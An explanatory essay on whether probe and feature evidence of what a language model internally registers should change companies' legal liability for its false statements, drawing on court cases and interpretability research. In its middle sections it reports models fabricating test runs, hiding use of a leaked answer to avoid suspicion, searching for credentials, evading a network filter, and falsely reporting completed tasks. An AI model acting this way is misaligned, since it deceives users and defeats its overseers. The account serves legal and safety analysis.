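# Should evidence of what an AI model internally knows change liability for its false statements?

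## The question, the people involved and one example

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce both true and false statements. When a model produces a false statement, researchers can sometimes measure patterns inside the model, called internal signals, that correlate with the statement being false, doubtful or deceptive. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as likely falsity, from the numbers the model computes as it produces the statement. Much of the law on false statements depends on what the defendant knew, suspected or should have checked. The question is whether an internal signal should count as knowledge, doubt, notice or carelessness on the part of the company that built or deployed the model.

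Suppose a home insurer runs a chatbot on its website. A customer planning a long trip asks whether the policy covers burst pipes while the house stands empty for 45 days, and the chatbot answers that it does. In fact cover stops after 30. The customer relies on the answer and leaves, a pipe bursts in the sixth week, and the insurer refuses to pay for the damage, which comes to $40,000. Nobody can seriously dispute that the answer was false, since anyone can hold it against the policy. What varies is who measured what:

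1. The ignored score. A probe flagged the answer as probably false. The insurer logged the score and ignored it.
2. The developer's score. Only the company that trained the model had the score. The insurer never saw it.
3. The switched-off probe. A probe existed, but the insurer had switched it off before the customer asked.
4. The replay. Nobody measured anything at the time. After the customer sued, an expert ran the recorded conversation through the model again, and a probe gave the answer a high score.

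The chatbot's words and the customer's loss are the same in all four versions, but most people would blame the insurer more in version 1 than in version 4.

### Who is who

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it in front of users. One company can do both, as Google does with Gemini. An insurer is more likely to rent its model from a developer. Version 2 depends on the resulting split between the company that talks to the customer and the company that can see inside the model.

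The user is the person who types the question. In the insurance example the user is also the one who gets hurt, but in the best-known lawsuits over chatbots the victim is a third party whom the model described falsely. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. He alleges that they contained false claims that he had been accused of sexual assault, had a criminal record and had taken part in the January 6 riot. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, at a stage when the court takes the facts in the complaint as true. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, sued Microsoft because its search engine had combined information about him with information about a namesake convicted of a serious felony.

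A person who loses money by acting on a false answer will usually sue for misrepresentation or fraud, and a person whose reputation suffers will sue for defamation. Either way, the plaintiff has to decide which company to sue. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson write that the legal publisher of a false output could be the system's owner, developer or deployer, and they leave the choice to the courts.

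### The ladder of fault

Lawyers distinguish grades of blame. The lowest is liability without fault, where the defendant pays because it broke a promise or because its activity caused harm, however careful it was. The next is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable company would take. Frazier and Volokh (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, compare a chatbot to a self-driving car. An injured pedestrian sues the company behind the car and argues that a better design would have avoided the accident. The jury usually has to decide whether the company left out some fairly cheap precaution. For the insurer, that precaution might be a test run of questions about empty houses.

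Recklessness means making a statement while recognizing that it may well be false. Willful blindness means believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, as when a manager suspects the chatbot gets vacancy questions wrong and cancels the audit to avoid finding out. Knowledge means being aware that the statement is false. Intent is the highest level and means that the defendant wants the false statement to mislead people.

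Starbuck's complaint alleges two of these levels of fault. He alleges intent, claiming that Google deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives dislike. He also alleges something closer to knowledge. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs dates from August 14. Companies ordinarily learn from letters like these that their models are making false statements. An internal signal, if it counts at all, would let a company learn this without receiving a letter.

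Claims differ in how high the plaintiff has to climb.

| Claim | Who usually brings it | Lowest rung that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, if the chatbot's answer binds the insurer | Customer | No fault needed |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Customer | Negligence |
| Defamation of a private person who proves actual loss | Third party | Negligence |
| Defamation of a public figure | Third party | Recklessness ("actual malice") |
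| Fraud | Customer | Knowledge of falsity, or a recognized lack of belief or basis ("scienter") |

Willful blindness has no row because it is not a claim of its own. Where courts accept it, it stands in for knowledge.

On the bottom rung, the internal signal makes no difference. If the chatbot's answer changed the contract, the insurer owes the money in all four versions, and nobody needs to examine the model's internals. The signal starts to matter where liability depends on care or belief. The higher the rung, the more a plaintiff would want it, because direct evidence of what a company believed is hard to get.

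### Why the customer sues a company and not the model

A language model is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and no court can collect $40,000 from it. It also does not fit the usual tests of fault, at least as lawyers now read them. Volokh, a libel scholar at the Hoover Institution, argues that a program cannot have a guilty mind because it has no mind, and that courts should therefore look at the mental state of the organization that created and operates the software.

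Air Canada made the opposite argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the real case most similar to the insurance example. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim, arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called this "a remarkable submission."

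A US federal appeals court has reached a similar conclusion in another field. In an August 2026 Techdirt story, Mike Masnick describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, never an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. Masnick adds that the hard part is working out which person.

This could change in unusual cases. In July 2026 Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Even under that plan, the defendant would be a firm with its own legal identity, and an ordinary insurer with a chatbot on its website would be no better off.

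Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's statement, but making a company responsible for a chatbot's words does not settle whether the company knows whatever registers inside the chatbot. Defamation law explicitly separates the two issues. Adams notes that a public figure who sues must eventually bring the guilty state of mind "home" to the people responsible for the publication, and that hardly any case law exists on how to do this when software produced the words.

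### Does Section 230 protect the company?

For most of the internet's history, a company in this position would have first invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

The protection does not apply when the service helped make the content. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (U.S. Congress, 1996) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A company whose chatbot generates an answer seems to fit that definition. Volokh argues that the suit is over information the company's own product generated, so there is no "somebody else" to sue. He allows one possible exception, for a model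 that merely repeats a falsehood from its training data. The more typical case is what he calls "gold in, garbage out", in which the model combines accurate sources into a false statement. The insurance example fits this pattern if the model had the correct policy, with its 30-day limit, to work from.

Defendants can also argue that Section 230 gives them immunity, and Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the precedents on both sides. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Google kept its immunity when a search snippet wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case, because Google had only trimmed spaces and changed the font in other people's text. Two trial courts have protected autocomplete suggestions on similar grounds, and a language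 model is, in a sense, autocomplete that produces much longer text. But a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them lost its immunity, even though the records came from elsewhere.

Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the trade group Chamber of Progress, has made the fullest case for protection. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports her view that users should carry the liability because the output depends entirely on what they type, though she concedes that a court would be hard to persuade. Her argument has some force when a user works hard to trick a model into a libel, and Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes her on that situation, where a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. The argument is weak in the case of the insurance customer, who supplied an honest question and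 the number 45 but not the answer. If the prompt made the user the author, the customer would be the author of the sentence that misled them. The statute's main authors also disagree with Miers. In March 2023 they said publicly that it would not protect AI chatbots, in comments the Congressional Research Service refers to.

Defendants' behavior is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a company can have other reasons for not raising a defense. Google offered three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's complaint (damages, publication and actual malice) but did not invoke Section 230. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a separate suit, did not invoke it either, and a commentator who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw the omission as "kind of a recognition" that the defense is probably not valid.

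No court has ruled on whether Section 230 protects a plain chatbot answer, and Crowell & Moring still described the question in August 2026 as one of first impression. The nearest decisions concern other products. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts several from the federal trial court in Northern California. In 2024 the court let X keep its immunity while using AI to moderate posts, but in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) it found that AI tools that enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside the statute, depending on the facts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think *Bouck* was wrongly decided, since an advertising tool works the same way whether the advertiser is honest or not. Section 230 probably does not protect the insurer or the developer in any of the four versions, but no appeals court has yet said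 so.

Germany has no Section 230, and a court there reached the question of liability faster. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against the company.

### The argument in five premises

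Immunity probably doesn't apply, so the case depends on fault, where the internal signal might change the result. The argument that it should change the result has five premises. A defendant needs to refute only one, though a premise can fail for one claim and hold for another.

1. The signal exists. While the model produced the answer about the empty house, it carried a measurable pattern that tracks falsity, and not just an unusual topic or an awkward phrase.
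2. The signal is reliable enough. A probe that wrongly flags 2 percent of true statements will, over 100,000 true answers, raise 2,000 false alarms. A single flag in the insurer's log means little until someone has worked out how many flags like it are wrong.
3. The signal counts as the company's. In version 1 the score sat in the insurer's own records, though perhaps no employee ever read it. In version 2 it sat with another company, and in version 4 it did not exist until the lawsuit.
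4. The legal test turns on it. Fraud depends on what the defendant believed and negligence on what a careful company would have done, so the same score could decide one claim and be beside the point in the other.
5. Using the signal does more good than harm. If a logged score is what makes the insurer liable, its lawyers will advise it to stop logging scores, and a rule meant to punish version 1 will produce more of versions 3 and 4.

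## What it can mean for a model to know a statement is false

People who say that a chatbot "knew" its answer was wrong could mean several things. The insurance chatbot's false answer about the empty house could have come from any of four states of the model, and measuring the model would give a different result for each.

| State of the model | In the insurance example | What a measurement could find |
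|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The model has no settled answer about empty houses and produces a plausible one | Low certainty |
| Asserting against the signal | The model registers the 30-day limit and answers yes anyway | A pattern that marks the answer as false |
| Deceiving | The model answers yes so that the customer won't cancel the policy | The same pattern, plus some trace of the aim |
| Mistaken | The model has an old policy with a 60-day limit | Nothing, because the answer registers as true |

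A human clerk would have a different level of fault in each row. A clerk who guesses is careless, or reckless if they realize they are guessing. A clerk who remembers the limit has knowledge, and one who wants to prevent a cancellation has intent. The clerk with the old policy may have done nothing wrong.

### Guessing, and errors despite knowing better

Researchers understand guessing best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model seems to have been guessing, since one that had memorized a wrong date would probably have repeated it.

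Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. The researchers compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. They also derive a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

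In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers in this way.

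OpenAI's public summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. The older model ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

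Newer models show the same trade-off. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, according to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report of its test results for the model.

When a model guesses, its internal activity can show doubt. The model has no basis for its answer, which is different from having a basis for thinking the answer false. Fraud law covers both, since scienter includes recognizing that one has no basis for a statement.

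Models make other errors despite having the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three fairly small open models on trivia questions. If a model consistently answered a plainly asked question correctly, they counted it as having the knowledge, then asked the question again in ways that tended to produce errors. To check this classification, they steered the models by adding a chosen pattern to their activations as they ran. Steering toward the truth should help only if the model contains the right answer. It removed up to 22 percent of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, and less than 8 percent of the others. *HACK* also found that in 9 to 43 percent of cases, models were highly certain of a wrong answer despite having the right one.

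"Knowledge" here means that the model gives the right answer when asked plainly. This doesn't show that anything marked the wrong answer as wrong while the model was producing it, but it would be useful evidence and easy to get. If the insurer's chatbot reliably answers "30 days" when asked "What is the vacancy limit?", an expert can establish this without examining the model's internals.

Simhi and colleagues put confident errors a model makes without knowing the right answer in a separate category, and note that the model may have memorized false information. In such a case, even a perfect probe for the model's own view of the answer would not flag the error. That result would not show that the insurer was blameless, because it may have been careless in loading an old policy into the system.

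### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, the activations. A probe turns such a list into a single score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, either for one token or averaged over the whole answer, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. *b* is a constant that shifts the total, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1.

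A real *h* has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82.

To learn *w* and *b*, researchers label statements as true or false, run them through the language model and record the activations. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, then adjusts *w* and *b* to make a penalty as small as possible. The penalty is −log(score) for a false statement and −log(1 − score) for a true one. A false statement that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 gets about 2.3, so the procedure pushes the scores of false statements up and those of true statements down. The language model doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on statements they held back.

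A probe trained this way picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may be falsity but may also be length, topic or wording. Zolfaghari (2026) encountered this problem in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari further trained one copy of each of five small models on correct answers and another copy on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five, probes could tell the copies' activations apart almost perfectly. But the extra training changed the activations whatever the answers were, and probes detected that change nearly as well. When the questions were reworded, the original probes did hardly better than chance. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" but does not claim that the models knew the right answers.

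A score of 0.93 in the insurer's log means the activations looked much more like those of the false training statements than those of the true ones. The share of such answers that are false depends on the probe's error rates and may not be 93 percent.

Developers do run probes like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the company trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of the model's post-training. Staff reviewed the most worrying results. The transcripts came from training rather than from conversations with customers, but the practice makes version 2 of the insurance example, in which only the developer has a score, fairly realistic.

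### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers have to decide what to look for before building a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of the model's activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "deception" or "security bypass".

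A feature's name is an interpretation, and the feature can be active for innocuous reasons. A "deception" feature, for example, may be active because the model is summarizing a novel about a con man. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using features to monitor training. Researchers flagged a transcript when a worrying feature was more active than in 99 percent of a comparison set, then had to exclude cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

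Attribution graphs trace which features raised or lowered the chance of a particular output, so they can help show why a model produced a false statement.

Anthropic used one to investigate a false statement by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Testers gave the model a math problem and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492. The model falsely reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the right answer. In their first analysis, the researchers found features related to deception, so they checked whether the model had meant to mislead.

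The graph indicated that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote down the result, a feature for numbers ending in 91, left over from that calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. Anthropic concluded that this, rather than intentional deception, caused the false report.

But features for deception and mistakes became active on the words that followed. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Just after "491", its description was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers let the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic infers that the model recognized the discrepancy after writing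 "491".

If that is right, the signal came too late to have shaped the false statement, but early enough for the model to correct it in the next sentence. Fraud depends on the state of mind at the time of the statement, so an expert witness would have to report the deception score for each word, not just the highest score for the whole answer.

Activation verbalizers have also produced the most quotable findings, which should be interpreted with the most care. In one test, Mythos 5 received a placeholder instead of an image. It described an image in detail anyway, while the verbalizer's output repeatedly described the model as fabricating. In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code in that session. The verbalizer's output at those words included the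 phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic's reviewers named this pattern "fabrication awareness". They also describe cases in which the model leaves out a caveat that it internally treats as important, which is close to what the insurance customer would allege about the 30-day limit.

Anthropic warns that a verbalizer's output can be fabricated. It also warns that this output, on its own, shows that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The researchers mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so these episodes show that such things happen but provide little evidence of how often.

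Steering can test whether a pattern influences the output, though a pattern that accompanies a behavior does not always simply promote it. An early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while it did. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature, the model used only ordinary methods. When they amplified it strongly, the model also stopped searching, but because it refused the task as unsafe.

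In another episode, features for secrecy and policy violation were active while the model wrote a workaround for a blocked setting. The verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, and saw no sign that the model treated this as wrong. A plaintiff who cited the "secrecy" label as evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong would be claiming more than the researchers did.

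### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes no special tools, and a judge can follow it more easily than a list of activations.

One example is what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". While working on a geometry problem during training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer derived 24 in one line and gave 48 in the next. This happened because an error in the training data had rewarded the model for answering 48. Using an attribution graph, Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Anthropic saw no distressed behavior of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

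This is the clearest case of a model asserting something despite a signal that it is false. The model wrote out the right answer in its calculation and then gave the wrong one, and nothing suggests an intent to deceive. Without the written calculation, an observer would have seen only a memorized mistake.

A model sometimes states a falsehood because its instructions push it to. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) pushed it to, it wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognized in its reasoning that the claims were false, but made them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm". If an insurer's system prompt told its chatbot to reassure customers about their cover, the model's reasoning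 might look similar. The system prompt, which a human wrote, would then be the more important evidence.

Deception requires an aim, and Anthropic's clearest evidence of one comes from an early version of Mythos Preview. The model's instructions barred it from reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. This was probably an accident, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating then became active, and the model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error around the figure, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "I need to avoid looking like I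 knew the ground truth".

The case is persuasive because the model stated its aim in its reasoning, the internal readings fit that aim, and widening the range makes little sense for any other purpose. Anthropic did not observe this behavior in the final version of the model. The evidence of an aim is weaker in every other episode. A plaintiff who had only the deception feature could not rule out the innocent explanation found in the 491 case.

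A model's written reasoning can also omit important information. Mythos 5, working under a rule against internet access, wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split a web address into fragments, which would get the address past the filter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning better than most earlier Claude models. An admission in a model's reasoning that a claim is false is therefore strong evidence that the model knew, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

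### Self-reports

Asking a model what it knew is an unreliable way to find out, though it seems the easiest, because the model's self-report is just more output. If the insurance customer opens a new chat and asks, "Did you know the limit was 30 days?", the model has no access to the activations from the earlier conversation. It produces a plausible reply, and the training that rewards guessing about birthdays also rewards guessing here.

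Simhi and colleagues cite research finding that models' statements about their own certainty are often unreliable. The browser-game model misreported its own work when it described test runs that never took place. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic looked for episodes in which the model's final account contradicted what it had done. On a set of shared tasks, it found them in 0.18 percent of episodes, compared with 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6. The check was built to catch only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

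A self-report can still be correct, and it can give an investigator a lead. But when a chatbot "admits" something about its design or motives, as Starbuck alleges Google's did, the admission needs independent support.

### Does any of this amount to knowledge?

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as a true belief held for good reason, so a model would know that its answer is false only if it believed that the answer was false. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can believe anything. Functionalists hold that a belief is any state that stores information and guides what its holder says and does in many situations. A model could have such states. Other philosophers think that belief also requires understanding or consciousness, which no probe can detect.

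A model does not necessarily know a statement is false just because someone can read that information off the model. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but trees do not know about droughts. A probe might find information that the model never uses. Zolfaghari's probes separated the two copies almost perfectly, but steering gave no reliable evidence that the pattern they detected affected what the models wrote.

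A representation that shapes the output has a better claim to count as knowledge. The precomputed 491 did so, as did whatever Simhi and colleagues' steering brought out. But the functionalist would ask for more than one effect. A person who believes that the limit is 30 days says so however the question is worded, advises a traveler accordingly, and notices when a colleague gets it wrong. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, which looks more like a set of habits than a belief.

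The reply is that people do this too. A tired claims handler who knows the limit may still tell a customer that 45 days is fine, and nobody concludes that the handler never knew it. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that the model knew the limit in general, not that it was aware of the error as it answered. The leaked-answer episode comes closest to showing that awareness, because the model used what it had learned to plan how to hide it.

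Developers describe their findings in stronger terms than their own caveats support. One pattern Anthropic lists is "The model makes something up and internally knows it was fabricated." A plaintiff's lawyer could use that sentence, but it describes readings from a tool that Anthropic itself does not treat as a reliable account of the model's thoughts.

The law may not need evidence of a model's internal states. Courts can't directly observe what a person knew, so they infer it from what the person had read, was told and did. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes something similar for models, a measure of honesty based entirely on behavior. The researchers fix in advance whether the model has access to the information it needs, then check whether its response is appropriate. One test is whether the model invents a value that is missing from a document it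 was given. Under this approach, a court would ask whether the insurance chatbot had the current policy to work from, and whether it answered, hedged or declined.

For negligence, the signal matters as a warning, whether or not the model believes anything. A landlord who ignores a smoke alarm is careless even though the alarm has no beliefs about fire. For fraud, someone must have the guilty state of mind. If an employee of the insurer read the score and understood it, the employee's belief is the relevant one. A judge would not have to decide whether a model can know anything unless the plaintiff wanted to treat the model like an employee, whose knowledge the law attributes to the company.

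## How reliable the internal signals are

A score in the insurer's log is only as reliable as the probe that produced it. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

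Suppose a probe gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each false answer with each true one gives six pairs. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC measures how well the scores rank the answers, but a company acting on the scores has to choose a threshold and flag every answer above it. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two false answers and raises no false alarm. A threshold of 0.35 catches both but also flags one of the three true answers. The AUC is the same either way, so a court would need to know the share of false answers the probe catches and its false-positive rate, both at the threshold the insurer used.

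A higher AUC doesn't always mean that a probe catches many more errors at a given false-positive rate. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced a simple probe with a small neural network, and the AUC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95. But at a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the share of invented details that the probe caught rose only from 69 to 70 percent.

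### What the tests found

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as famous people and court cases. Another model with web search then checked the names, dates and citations and labeled the ones it couldn't support as hallucinated. On Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, a simple probe detected the hallucinated details with an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, a method that has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the probe caught 65 percent of the hallucinated details and semantic entropy 39 percent.

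The labels were imperfect too. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling system found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the details they had left unchanged. They also tried using probe scores to make a model decline doubtful questions, but achieving a meaningful cut in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

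These probes are meant to detect false claims about the world, but the insurance chatbot's error was to contradict a document. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) studied that kind of error in *Grounding Probes*. They gave a model, the observer, a source text, a question and another model's answer, then trained a probe on the observer's activations to detect claims the source did not support. Trained on 15,090 human-labeled answers, the probe reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 on 2,700 new ones, depending on the observer. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried just one wording of the question.

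The probe did worse on the more accurate models. Unsupported claims appeared in 56 percent of answers from the worst of the six models and 9 percent of GPT-4's. The probe was graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. At the standard threshold, it scored 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on the two models with error rates near 10 percent. All six models date from 2023. An insurer's chatbot in 2026 probably makes fewer such errors, so the lower score is likely the better guide to how well a probe would work on it.

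The gap between a high AUC and a usable detector is widest in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or an order from an apparent authority. A language model judge compared each model's report to the user with the record of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A probe for false reports like this had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the runs containing them at a 2 percent false-positive rate, and 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate.

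Those percentages are rough because they represent 21 and 7 runs out of 37. Zhang and colleagues also set the false-positive rate per turn of the conversation but counted catches per whole run, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, a 2 percent rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28 percent of honest 16-turn runs. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but it would still be well above 2 percent.

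### Whose activations the probe read

Zhang and colleagues could not read Gemini's activations because Google doesn't release the model. Instead, they replayed Gemini's conversations through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from another company, and probed GLM's activations. Their probe therefore measured how GLM processed Gemini's words, not what happened inside Gemini. The observer in *Grounding Probes* has the same limitation.

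A court should care about this difference because an observer model's score is closer to a second reader's opinion of a letter than to evidence of what the writer was thinking. The score can help show that an answer was false, or that a careful company could have caught the error. It is weak evidence of what the speaking model registered, since the observer may recognize an error that the speaker missed. This problem could easily arise in version 4 of the insurance example. If the insurer rents a closed model and the developer won't cooperate, the customer's expert has to replay the conversation through a different model.

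It is unclear how much better a model's own activations predict whether it will answer correctly than another model's activations do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. That could be because models tend to get the same questions right, so the researchers separately examined questions on which the models differed. On those questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

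Sometimes the visible text is enough to predict whether an answer is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, because these models tended to fail by writing fragments. Crude grading could also create a false internal signal. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, the probes partly learned to predict the keywords.

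In another of their tests, a very small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.89 without it. If larger commercial models behave similarly, an expert could get much of the evidence from output probabilities, which a developer may be more willing to hand over than activations.

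The strongest evidence that a probe can detect something about the model beyond its text comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. Nobody could have told them apart by reading the text, but a probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

### What the probe has learned to detect

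A probe that passes every test in one setting can fail in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a simple game in which a model receives a secret value and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one.

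Jayabahu trained two such probes under slightly different instructions. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so the second ranked them almost exactly backwards.

The game is artificial, with one-symbol answers and a secret that appears in the prompt, so it doesn't show that commercial probes fail this badly. But an insurer could make the same mistake by testing its probe only on routine questions that the chatbot answers correctly. If the system prompt tells the chatbot to reassure customers, the probe might detect departures from the reassuring answer, and it would then give the false answer about the empty house a low score.

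Probes also lose accuracy in less contrived tests when the setting changes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other kinds, where its AUC was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes trained directly on each new kind reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information and the original probe had learned the wrong pattern.

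A probe's performance depends heavily on the choices of whoever builds it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used to build them. Two honest experts could therefore reach different results on the same conversation.

Even in a familiar setting, a probe for falsity may be tracking the model's judgement of a statement rather than whether the statement is false. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected correct answers that a model rejected when asked to judge them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. Standard correctness probes mostly rated the endorsed wrong answers as more correct than the rejected right ones.

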